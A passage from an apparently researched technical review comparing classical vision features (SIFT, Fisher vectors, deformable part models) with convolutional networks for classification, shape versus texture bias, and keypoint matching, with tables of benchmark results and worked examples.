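| KTH-T2b, 11 materials | 70.8% | 75.4% | 81.8% |
| FMD, 10 materials | 59.8% | 77.4% | 79.8% |
| MIT Indoor, 67 kinds of indoor scene | 54.9% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 17.5% | 54.6% | 66.7% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, 20 kinds of object | 59.9% | 81.7% | 84.9% |

The PASCAL figures are mean average precision, which measures how well a system ranks images that contain an object above images that do not. The other figures are accuracies.

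The classical encoding outperformed the network's own fully connected layer on all five tests, even for birds and objects, where one might expect arrangement to matter. On most tests, the descriptors made a larger difference than the encoding. Adding SIFT to the best combination improved results by at most about one point and sometimes made them worse.

The advantage over SIFT depends on the network and the layer. With VGG-M, which is closer to AlexNet, the Fisher vector reached 73.3% on KTH-T2b, and its gain over SIFT was within the variation between test runs. SIFT was competitive with VGG-M's first few layers, but the third and later layers clearly outperformed it. Deeper layers cover larger patches than a SIFT descriptor, so patch size may explain part of the improvement.

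Discarding spatial arrangement also made the features easier to reuse. On MIT Indoor, the fully connected layer of a network trained on scenes scored 65.0%, against 58.6% for a similar network trained on ImageNet. With Fisher vectors, the ImageNet network scored slightly higher, at 69.7% against 67.6%. Cimpoi and colleagues suggest that the convolution layers are less specific to a particular dataset than the fully connected ones.

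### BagNet

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 convolutions replace most of the 3×3 ones. Each output of its last convolution layer therefore depends on only a small patch of the image. A linear classifier scores each patch for every category, and the network averages the scores over all patches. This averaging discards the position of each patch, as a bag of visual words does, though BagNet has no explicit vocabulary.

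The table gives top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. The figures for 9-pixel patches and for ResNet-50 come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The last column shows how closely BagNet's category scores follow those of VGG-16.

| System | Patch width in pixels | Top-5 accuracy | Correlation with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical bags of features | Various | Up to 75% | – |
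| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0% | 0.70 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 87.6% | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | – |

BagNet matches AlexNet with 17-pixel patches and far outperforms the classical systems with 33-pixel patches. Cimpoi and colleagues used SIFT patches 32 pixels wide at the original image scale, and rescaled the images to cover other sizes. Better measurements of small patches could therefore account for most of the progress from SIFT to ResNet-50. Larger structures and the arrangement of patches still matter, since ResNet-50 makes over 40% fewer errors than BagNet-33.

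BagNet's most informative patches often differ from those a designer would have chosen. It recognises a tench, a large fish, partly by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. It identifies book jackets mainly by their lettering, so it confuses them with printed T-shirts.

A network can classify images accurately without using the arrangement of their parts, but this does not prove that ordinary networks ignore arrangement. In one of several tests of whether they do, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a texture synthesis program, which preserves local patterns but not their layout. VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find such images much harder to recognise. The program preserves statistics of a network's hidden layers, which may favour VGG-16, and it does not work with ResNets.

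Brendel and Bethge's masking test covers more networks. They masked about a quarter of each image in a grid of separate squares and compared the combined effect with the sum of the individual effects. In a BagNet, the two are equal when the masked patches are well separated. In VGG-16, parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted, so the network behaves much like a bag of features. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, including ResNet-152, which therefore behave less like one.

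### Deformable part models

The main classical alternative to visual words keeps the arrangement but allows it to bend. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, describe an object by a coarse root filter that covers all of it and several part filters at twice the resolution. A person model might have parts for the head and the right shoulder. Every filter is a template of weights that the program slides over a grid of HOG histograms. For a given placement of the filters, the score is

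score = Σ F<sub>i</sub> · h(p<sub>i</sub>) − Σ d<sub>i</sub> · (dx<sub>i</sub>, dy<sub>i</sub>, dx<sub>i</sub>², dy<sub>i</sub>²) + b

The first sum adds the responses of the root and all parts, where F<sub>i</sub> is a filter and h(p<sub>i</sub>) the HOG values under it at position p<sub>i</sub>. The second sum covers only the parts and subtracts a penalty for displacement, where dx<sub>i</sub> and dy<sub>i</sub> give a part's position relative to the root. The penalty works like a spring, and the numbers d<sub>i</sub> set its stiffness and resting position. The constant b shifts the total.

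The program places each part where response minus cost is highest. Here is an example for a head filter in one dimension, with a cost of half the squared displacement:

```
distance from resting position      0      1      2      3      4
response of the head filter         2      5      4      3      9
cost                                0     0.5     2     4.5     8
response minus cost                 2     4.5     2    -1.5     1
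```

The head is placed one step from its resting position, although the filter responds more strongly four steps away. That stronger response may come from another person's head.

The detector must repeat this search for every possible position of the root. With 10,000 positions, trying every pair would take 100 million comparisons per part. An algorithm called a distance transform gets the same result in time proportional to the number of positions. To handle large differences in appearance, such as those between the side and front views of a bicycle, the detector has several complete models, called components, and uses the highest of their scores.

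People designed this structure, but training set the filters and springs. The training images had boxes around whole objects but no labels for parts. Such labels would be hard to provide, since it is unclear what the right parts of a sofa are. Training began with eight parts placed over regions where the root filter had large weights. It then alternated between finding the best positions for the parts in each image and adjusting the filters with those positions fixed. Learning parts without part labels is therefore not unique to neural networks.

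### The part model as a network

Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, rewrote the detector as a stack of layers:

1. A convolution layer applies the root and part filters.
2. A pooling layer replaces each part response with the best value of response minus cost.
3. A second convolution adds up the root and part responses at the right offsets. Its filter has a single 1 in each channel, at the part's resting position, and zeros elsewhere.
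4. A final layer takes the maximum over the components.

The second step generalises max pooling. Ordinary max pooling applies no penalty to displacements inside its window and an infinite penalty to those outside it. In the head example, a window reaching one step to each side would give 5, and one reaching four steps would give 9. The part model instead applies a penalty that rises gradually with displacement, at a rate learned in training.

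This construction is exact, unlike the conversion of SIFT's binning into standard layers, but it uses a non-standard pooling layer. It works for any part model that an algorithm can solve in a fixed number of steps. Models whose parts form loops, such as an arm, a hand and a tool that are each connected to the other two, generally need repeated approximation and do not fit into a network of fixed depth.

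Girshick and colleagues then replaced HOG with the output of the fifth convolution layer of an AlexNet-like network and trained part models on it. They measured mean average precision for detecting the 20 PASCAL VOC 2007 object classes.

| Features | Parts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | None | 25.2% |
| HOG | 8 | 33.7% |
| Fifth layer | None | 43.3% |
| Fifth layer | 4 | 44.2% |
| Fifth layer | 8 | 44.4% |
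| Fifth layer after 3×3 max pooling | None | 45.2% |

Adding parts raised the score by 8.5 points with HOG features but by only about one point with network features. Simple max pooling helped the network features more than explicit parts did. Girshick and colleagues take this as a sign that units in the fifth layer already act as parts shared by many categories. One of these units responded strongly to faces, but only within a narrow range of sizes, whereas HOG features for a face are much the same at any size.

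The comparison supports this view without proving it. Each fifth-layer response covers 163×163 pixels, so a template of such responses includes much more context than a HOG template of the same size. The HOG models also had six components, while the network models had three.

In these experiments the network's filters stayed fixed. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) presents a system that trains the network and the part model together. The system's deformation layer extends max pooling with an offset for each part and a penalty for displacement.

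### Part and object units

If units in later layers act as object parts, some should respond to particular parts. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked for such units in two networks with AlexNet's layout. One had learned to recognise ImageNet's object categories. The other had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without labels for the objects in them. For each unit, the researchers showed online workers the regions of 60 images that activated it most. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. The researchers counted a unit as interpretable if more than 75% of its images fitted the theme.

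In the last pooling layer of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six each detected a different type of lamp. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, but at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for distinguishing a scene category from the others. Training thus seems to produce object units because they help with the task. Some earlier scene recognition systems also used banks of object detectors, but people had to train those detectors with object labels.

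Zhou and colleagues covered small squares of an image and measured the effect on units in this layer. They estimated that the units respond to areas about 72 pixels wide on average, though their inputs span 195 pixels. An area of that size often contains only a small object or part of a larger one.

Stricter tests find fewer parts. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, turned AlexNet's units into detectors for 105 kinds of labelled part. They corrected the position and size of each detection and searched for the best combination of units. Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts had a working detector, and these were mostly large or distinctive parts such as torsos, heads and wheels. In a second test, people judged that on average only 7% of the units responded consistently to a part of a given kind of object, compared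 with 40% of the roughly nine units that mattered most for recognising that object. Researchers who study the most useful units can therefore easily overestimate how common units that respond to parts are.

A unit's strongest responses can also be misleading. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes an AlexNet unit that counts as a butterfly detector by the 75% rule, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 images were only 5% of the 1,241 butterfly images, and some butterflies did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms, over 99% of the images that activated the unit showed something else.

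That last figure partly reflects how rare butterflies are among more than 720,000 images. Even if a unit responded to every butterfly and to only 2% of other images, 92% of its responses would be to images without butterflies. The missed butterflies are better evidence against calling the unit a detector. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarch butterflies than in other categories.

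### Learned units and engineered parts

Several units in InceptionV1 resemble the filters of a part model. In mixed3a, some units detect eyes by combining small curves and circles from earlier layers. Mixed3b has rough detectors for very small heads. *Zoom In*, the 2020 study by Olah and colleagues, describes a unit in a later layer that detects cars from windows above wheels. The unit's weights perform the same function as the part model's second convolution, which adds up the responses to parts at their expected positions.

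The two designs still organise parts differently. In the classical detector, each part filter belongs to one component of one category and has its own penalty for moving away from its expected position. In a network, any unit in the next layer can use the output of a unit that responds to eyes. The network tolerates displacement through fixed pooling windows and through weights spread over neighbouring positions. Sharing parts saves computation but makes it harder to tell which object a unit helps detect.

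Other units have no close classical counterpart. Some mixed3b units detect partings in fur, like those in human hair, by combining simpler fur units whose directions converge. A texton histogram can record that an area contains fur in two directions, but not that the hairs diverge from a line. Such a specific unit is probably useful because ImageNet has many dog categories. The mixed4a unit for the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle has a partial classical counterpart. A part model could learn a filter for a cup's rim from one viewpoint, but not one that several kinds of container share.

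Polysemantic units, such as the one that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, differ most from engineered parts. Each part filter in the classical detector is trained to help find one category, so training gives no advantage to a filter that combines unrelated objects. Even a unit with a single meaning can be easy to mislabel. An automatic method matched one mixed3b unit most closely to cats, but the researchers who catalogued the layer thought it detected whiskers pointing left.

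### Texture against shape

Finding units that respond to eyes and wheels does not show how much a network's final answer depends on the shape of the whole object. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images whose texture and shape belong to different categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images in 16 categories using style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose a category.

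The shares below include only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

InceptionV1 has units for curves and object boundaries, yet its output matched the texture in more than two-thirds of these answers. A network can therefore detect pieces of shape without relying on them much to classify an image.

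ResNet-50's architecture does not force it to prefer texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless for recognition. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape over texture 81% of the time. Its top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs was 82.6%, while a network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted ones. Even after training on the repainted images, BagNets reached only 48.9% on them with 33-pixel patches and 10.0% with 9-pixel patches. Unlike the repainted images, ImageNet's photographs allow a network to succeed largely on local detail.

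### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of the cue-conflict test. The patterns used to repaint the objects included colours and pieces of outline as well as texture. The texture also covered the background, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. A network that follows texture when the cues disagree may still depend on shape in ordinary photographs.

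Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

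| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images with text) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

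The basic ResNet-50 lost by far the most accuracy in the 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture.

By the researchers' own measures, however, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A larger drop after shuffling would therefore be expected even from a network that used both cues equally. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between pieces, which Burgert and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the results. The pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of 33-pixel patches would lie entirely inside one piece. Even a BagNet, which ignores how patches are arranged, would get mostly damaged patches.

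Part of the dispute is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape, while Burgert and colleagues would count a bottle's contours as local shape. Both groups' results are consistent with a network that recognises objects mainly by small, distinctive patterns, such as an eye or a patch of fur, and gives less weight to the overall outline. The groups also disagree about whether this preference is a fixed property of convolutional networks.

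Newer evidence on that last point is clearer and agrees with the retraining experiment. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same layout, but modern training more than doubled the accuracy that remained after the 6×6 shuffle. CLIP came closest to people in all four conditions, but the transformer trained on images alone did about as well as the modern ResNet-50, so attention between distant patches does not seem to be the main reason. The subject of the training images also matters, since ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and most of those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

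### Joining fragments into contours

Shuffling and repainting change many properties of an image at once. Breaking an object's outline into separate pieces, so that no small patch is enough to identify it, tests global shape more specifically. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, drew 48 everyday objects from 12 categories with fragmented outlines. One version used short line segments that followed the outline, and another used round dots, which have no direction. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum that would fit without overlapping.

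Researchers gave the test to 50 people and 1,038 networks. People still recognised half of the objects with 35% of the fragments, while most networks scored barely above the 8.3% expected from guessing. Most networks scored this low even after the researchers trained a new linear classifier for each one on 120 fragmented images. The same networks mostly did well on complete line drawings, so their difficulty came from the gaps rather than the lack of texture.

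Performance correlated more strongly with the amount of training data (0.81) than with the amount of computation per image (0.33), and the type of network mattered less than either. Only networks trained on around five billion images began to approach human performance. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, came close to it without any extra training.

Both people and networks did better with line segments than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference an integration bias and take it as a sign that the viewer joins fragments whose directions agree. The bias was larger in networks trained on more data (correlation 0.59). Small ResNet-18 networks also developed it when their training included fragmented images. In the cue-conflict test, several of these networks classified images by shape even more often than the ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs,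 although they became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour images.

Classical systems and many models of the visual cortex have built-in rules for linking fragments. These results suggest that a network can learn something with a similar effect from enough examples. Other researchers still change the network itself. For example, *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) proposes max pooling over positions spaced further apart.

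The networks trained on the most data also tended to be larger and to have different training goals, so the correlations cannot isolate the effect of data. The integration bias is also indirect evidence, because a network can use the outline direction given by each line segment without connecting the segment to its neighbours. Lonnqvist and colleagues measured the networks' answers, not the responses of individual units, so it is unknown whether the best networks link fragments by anything like co-circularity, the classical rule that two neighbouring fragments should fit the same circle.

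## Matching points between images

SIFT has lasted longest in matching points between images. A program finds pixels in several photographs of a scene that show the same physical point, then uses them to work out where each camera was and which way it faced. Researchers call this structure from motion when the program also reconstructs the points in three dimensions. COLMAP, a widely used program for the task, still uses SIFT by default. Learned systems now match the most difficult pairs of photographs much better than they did a few years ago, but improved versions of SIFT remain competitive in some reconstructions.

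### Why precise location matters

Suppose two cameras stand side by side, 1 metre apart, each with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A point Z metres away shifts sideways by 1,000/Z pixels between the two photographs, so a point 50 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If the program misplaces that point by one pixel in one photograph, it measures a shift of 19 or 21 pixels and estimates the distance as 52.6 or 47.6 metres. Similar errors affect the estimated camera positions.

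A one-pixel shift in the position of a wheel doesn't matter to an object classifier. Its pooling layers are designed to discard such differences, as are HOG's 8-pixel cells. A matching system needs a precise position for each point as well as a descriptor that tolerates small shifts. SIFT uses a separate detector to locate each point, so the descriptor can tolerate these shifts without making the position less precise.

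### SIFT's keypoint detector

The SIFT detector finds spots that stand out from their surroundings at some scale. *PySIFT* (Sivakumar, Rahman and Matta, 2026) describes its steps in a version for graphics processors. The program computes a series of increasingly blurred difference-of-Gaussians images, which approximate the Laplacians from scale-space theory.

Take a bright spot whose brightness falls off as a Gaussian, with a peak 1 unit above the background. If each blur is √2 times as wide as the last, the differences at the centre of the spot are:

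```
blur widths compared    1.4, 2    2, 2.8   2.8, 4   4, 5.7   5.7, 8   8, 11.3
spot of width 3         -0.13     -0.16    -0.17    -0.14    -0.10    -0.06
spot of width 6         -0.05     -0.08    -0.13    -0.16    -0.17    -0.14
```

The lowest value moves two columns to the right when the spot doubles in size. The column with the extreme value therefore indicates the spot's size, which SIFT uses to set the size of the descriptor's patch. A dark spot gives the same numbers with positive signs.

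A pixel becomes a candidate keypoint if its value is higher than all 26 of its neighbours or lower than all of them. Eight of these neighbours are in the same difference image, and nine are in each of the two adjacent ones. The program discards candidates that have low contrast or lie on straight edges, where the brightness curves sharply in one direction but hardly at all in the other. It rejects edge points because neighbouring points along the same edge look alike.

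The detector then refines the position to a fraction of a pixel by fitting a curved surface to the neighbouring values. In one dimension, if three adjacent pixels have the values 4, 10 and 8, the parabola through them peaks a quarter of a pixel to the right of the middle one. Finally, a 36-bin histogram of gradient directions gives the keypoint its main direction.

### The ratio test and geometric checking

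A collection of 1,000 photographs contains 499,500 pairs. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep learning reforms image matching*, extracting keypoints and descriptors once per photograph takes much less computation than processing each pair from scratch. For each pair, the program then only has to match each descriptor in one photograph to the most similar descriptor in the other.

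Many of these nearest neighbours are wrong, especially on buildings with rows of identical windows. The ratio test divides the distance to the nearest descriptor by the distance to the second nearest and rejects the match if the result exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. Distances of 0.30 and 0.60 give a ratio of 0.5, so the match passes. Distances of 0.30 and 0.32 give 0.94, so the program rejects the match, although the nearest descriptor is equally close in both cases. Another common check keeps a match only if each descriptor is the other's nearest neighbour.

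Geometry provides a stricter check. If the scene does not move, there is a 3×3 matrix F, the fundamental matrix, such that every correct match satisfies

x′ᵀFx = 0

where x and x′ are the positions of the point in the two photographs, each written as (column, row, 1). The equation restricts the match of x to a single line in the other photograph. To find the matrix despite wrong matches, a method called RANSAC repeatedly picks a few matches at random, calculates the camera geometry from them and counts how many other matches agree. It keeps the geometry with the most agreement.

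Five correct matches are enough to estimate the relative pose of two cameras if their internal settings are known. When half the matches are correct, one in 32 random sets of five contains no errors. When only a fifth are correct, the proportion drops to one in 3,125, so an algorithm has to try many more sets to find one without errors.

### Learned replacements

Researchers have trained networks for each of these steps. SuperPoint (2018) finds and describes keypoints with a single convolutional network. Its training begins with synthetic shapes, whose corners are known, and continues on warped copies of real photographs. HardNet (2017) replaces only the descriptor. It takes a patch of 32×32 pixels around a keypoint, which can come from SIFT's detector, and produces 128 numbers, as SIFT does. Its training uses a loss of the form

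L = max(0, τ + d<sub>same</sub> − d<sub>other</sub>)

Here d<sub>same</sub> is the distance between the descriptors of two patches that show the same point, d<sub>other</sub> is the distance to the most similar descriptor of a different point in the batch, and τ is a margin. If τ is 1, d<sub>same</sub> is 0.4 and d<sub>other</sub> is 0.9, the loss is 0.5. Like the ratio test, this formula compares the correct match with the closest incorrect one.

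LightGlue (2023) replaces the matching step. It is a transformer that takes the positions and descriptors of all keypoints in both photographs and revises each descriptor in light of the others, first within a photograph and then across the pair. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2026), who build on LightGlue in *LoMa*, turn the revised similarities S<sub>ij</sub> into match scores by multiplying two sets of proportions:

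P<sub>ij</sub> = (e<sup>S<sub>ij</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>S<sub>kj</sub></sup>) · (e<sup>S<sub>ij</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>S<sub>ik</sub></sup>)

apart from a constant that scales the similarities. Suppose point A1 is equally similar to B1 and B2, while A2 clearly resembles B2:

```
          similarity            match score
          B1    B2              B1     B2
A1         2     2             0.44   0.13
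A2         0     3             0.01   0.70
```

The ratio test would reject A1 because its two best candidates, B1 and B2, are tied. The joint score matches A1 with B1 because A2 matches B2 more closely than A1 does.

### Results from 2014 and 2017

In *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2014) compared SIFT descriptors with features from a network with AlexNet's architecture. The network's features beat SIFT on every kind of image change except blur, and their lead over SIFT was about as large as SIFT's lead over raw pixels. The researchers had expected the network to do badly, because they thought training it to tell categories apart would make it ignore the fine details that matching needs.

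A second network, trained without category labels, did slightly better still and also beat SIFT on blur. It learned to recognise 16,000 patches after random rotations, blurring and changes of size, colour and contrast. These changes resemble those the researchers applied to 16 photographs for the test, but an older benchmark of real photographs gave much the same ranking. A separate detector supplied the same regions to every method, so the experiment compared only descriptors.

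Three years later, Schönberger, Hardmeier and colleagues compared features by using them to build whole reconstructions in *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features*. They included DSP-SIFT, an improved SIFT that averages histograms over several patch sizes in case the detector has misjudged the scale. DSP-SIFT placed 1,583 of 2,364 internet photographs in a model of the Roman Forum, compared with 1,450 for TFeat, the best learned descriptor, and 1,407 for ordinary SIFT. DSP-SIFT was ahead on most of the large collections, but TFeat placed more of the 6,514 photographs of Cornell University's campus, with 5,428 to DSP-SIFT's 4,946.

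The learned descriptors generally found more of the correct matches between two photographs than ordinary SIFT did. The reconstructions built from those matches were typically no better, because extra matches add little where SIFT already finds enough.

The comparison also included LIFT, which has a learned detector. LIFT had the largest reprojection error on all nine collections, at 0.59 to 0.83 pixels, compared with 0.30 to 0.64 for SIFT. This error is the distance between a keypoint and the place where the reconstructed 3D point should appear in the photograph. Schönberger and colleagues took LIFT's larger error as a sign that it located keypoints less precisely. Precision did not decide the overall ranking, though, because DSP-SIFT also had slightly larger errors than ordinary SIFT but usually built more complete models.

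### Light and dark keypoints

Newer detectors learn directly from whether a point can be found again. Edstedt, Bökman and colleagues (2025) trained one by reinforcement learning in *DaD*. The network chooses 512 points in each of two photographs of a scene. Known depths and camera positions show where each point should appear in the other photograph, and the network gets a reward of 1 for every pair of chosen points that agree to within 0.25% of the image height.

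When training included rotated images, the network learned to mark only light points or only dark ones, depending on the run. Edstedt and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical pair of photographs that show the same ten white and ten black points, where a detector may choose ten points in each. If it picks five of each colour at random, each point picked in one photograph has a 50% chance of being picked in the other, and the expected reward is 5. If it picks all the white points in both, or all the black points in both, the reward is 10. Two earlier learned detectors, ALIKED (when trained on rotated images) and REKD, also marked only dark points.

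SIFT's detector also finds two kinds of point, since bright spots give minima in the difference of Gaussians, D, and dark spots give maxima. Edstedt and colleagues' solution resembles SIFT's, though they do not draw this parallel. They trained a third network to reproduce, at each pixel, the larger of the light and dark detectors' scores. Searching for both minima and maxima in SIFT is roughly equivalent to looking for peaks in |D|, which is the larger of D and −D.

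In SIFT, inverting the brightness of a photograph turns each maximum into a minimum at the same position. DaD's two detectors, however, find different features. The light detector marks the centres of blobs, as SIFT does, while the dark detector marks corners. The dark detector marked blobs in some training runs and corners in others, and the researchers chose a corner detector because it performed better. They also tried to make a single network treat light and dark alike by inverting one photograph of each pair during training, but the resulting detectors were worse. DaD's split into light and dark comes from the limited number of points, whereas SIFT's maxima and minima follow from its formula.

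Combining the two detectors raised accuracy by less than one point over the better one. DaD's advantage over SIFT is larger when a program can use only a few keypoints. The table shows how well different detectors' points worked for recovering camera positions on MegaDepth-1500, a set of 1,500 pairs of photographs of two landmarks. The same separate network matched the points in every case, so descriptors did not affect the results.

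| Detector | 512 points | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 48.9 | 58.8 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| SuperPoint | 57.5 | 63.3 | 65.6 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| ALIKED | 63.8 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| DaD | 64.9 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 68.8 |

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on the larger of two angular errors, one in the camera's rotation and one in the direction between the cameras. An image pair with an error of 1 degree counts 80%, one with 4 degrees counts 20%, and one with 5 degrees or more counts 0%.

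With 4,096 or more keypoints, SIFT's detector performed as well as SuperPoint's and scored within about three points of DaD. With 512 keypoints, it scored 16 points below DaD. SIFT evidently finds enough good keypoints but is worse than DaD at picking out the best ones.

Edstedt and colleagues also tried a reward that increased as the two choices got closer together. This made the learned detector's keypoints more precise but the estimated camera positions less accurate, possibly because the keypoints were less varied.

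### Replacing SIFT one part at a time

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that researchers were wrong to replace SIFT's descriptor. They started from an improved SIFT that averages over patch sizes, as DSP-SIFT does, and takes the square root of each number in the descriptor to reduce the influence of large values. They then replaced parts of it with learned ones, including OriNet, a network that estimates a keypoint's main direction.

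HPatches consists mostly of flat scenes. Its score here is the share of matches within 10 pixels of the correct place. The other two scores measure the accuracy of camera positions, with some credit for errors of up to 10 degrees.

| Direction and descriptor | Listed matcher | HPatches | IMC Phototourism | MegaDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SIFT | Ratio test | 0.897 | 0.506 | 0.232 |
| Improved SIFT | Ratio test | 0.919 | 0.517 | 0.288 |
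| OriNet, improved SIFT | Ratio test | 0.897 | 0.464 | 0.253 |
| SIFT direction, HardNet | Ratio test | 0.892 | 0.387 | 0.189 |
| OriNet, HardNet | Ratio test | 0.913 | 0.377 | 0.171 |
| Improved SIFT | LightGlue | 0.921 | 0.517 | 0.286 |
| OriNet, HardNet | LightGlue | 0.571 | 0.378 | 0.172 |
| SuperPoint | LightGlue | 0.975 | 0.485 | 0.216 |

Replacing the improved SIFT descriptor with HardNet lowered accuracy on IMC Phototourism, a collection of landmark photographs, from 0.517 to 0.387. HardNet also did worse than ordinary SIFT, so the improvements to SIFT do not fully explain the gap. SuperPoint with LightGlue had the best score on HPatches but did worse than SIFT on the two collections of real buildings. The HPatches score uses flat scenes and a tolerance of 10 pixels, so it is a weak test of precise location.

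The comparison in the table is less even than it looks. According to a footnote, SuperPoint used the ratio test instead of LightGlue on IMC Phototourism and MegaDepth so that all methods were treated alike. But in preliminary experiments, Schönberger and colleagues had found that the ratio test suited only SIFT among their descriptors, because it depends on how the distances between descriptors are distributed. Using the same test for every method can therefore put learned descriptors at a disadvantage, and this may also have affected HardNet.

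The results for LightGlue on these two collections are also puzzling. Switching from the ratio test to LightGlue changed the scores by at most 0.002, both for improved SIFT and for OriNet with HardNet. Improved SIFT processed slightly more pairs per second with LightGlue, taking about 90 milliseconds per pair, even though Sivakumar and colleagues report that LightGlue's matching alone takes 186 milliseconds. They attribute this to LightGlue stopping early on easy pairs. The runs may also have used the ratio test instead of LightGlue, in which case they don't measure LightGlue's performance.

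Sivakumar and colleagues also do not state how many keypoints each method could use, a number that matters a great deal in the DaD results. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) varies this number from 128 to 8,192 for SIFT and several learned methods.

### Better matchers and more data

The method of rejecting bad matches can matter more than the features. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on MegaDepth, SIFT with plain nearest-neighbour matching and RANSAC scored 3.4 on the 5-degree scale used for DaD. Adding NCMNet+, a network trained to filter out wrong matches, raised the score to 41.8 with the same keypoints and descriptors. SuperPoint with LightGlue scored 50.5. On YFCC100M, another outdoor collection, the best SIFT combination scored 36.9 and SuperPoint with LightGlue scored 39.0. A benchmark that tests SIFT without such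 a filter therefore greatly understates what its features can do.

LoMa improves learned matching mainly through training data. Nordström and colleagues combined DaD's keypoints with an existing descriptor network and a matcher of LightGlue's design. They trained the descriptor and matcher on 17 datasets, whereas earlier systems of this kind typically used one or a few.

Nordström and colleagues also made a harder test, HardMatch. Most benchmarks take their image pairs from successful 3D reconstructions, so existing software has already matched the photographs. Zhang and colleagues add that the supposedly true camera positions in such benchmarks come from COLMAP and that nobody has checked their accuracy independently. For HardMatch, Nordström and colleagues searched 100 categories of Wikimedia Commons for pairs on which RoMa v2, a strong matching network, gave uncertain matches. They marked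 corresponding points by hand in 1,000 pairs, which include drawings matched with photographs, night with day, and views taken more than a century apart.

The largest version of LoMa scored 54.3 on HardMatch, 18.6 points more than LightGlue with ALIKED features. For large changes of viewpoint, LoMa scored 30.9 and LightGlue scored 10.5. Extra data accounted for more than half of the improvement on the validation pairs. Changing the detector and descriptor raised the score from 36.3 to 42.0, training on all the datasets raised it to 51.1, and longer training and a larger matcher raised it to 52.9.

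*LoMa* includes no comparison with SIFT features, so the 18.6-point gain measures progress over an earlier learned system. The researchers did use SIFT keypoints, together with DaD's, to reconstruct the scenes in one of the 17 training datasets.

Matching is comparatively easy on HPatches, and the score depends more on accurate positions. The largest LoMa led LightGlue with ALIKED there by only 0.2 points at a tolerance of 3 pixels, so its gains seem to come mostly from finding matches that other systems miss. LoMa also performs poorly when one image is rotated relative to the other, whereas SIFT's descriptor is designed to tolerate rotation. Nordström and colleagues have since extended LoMa to handle such cases.

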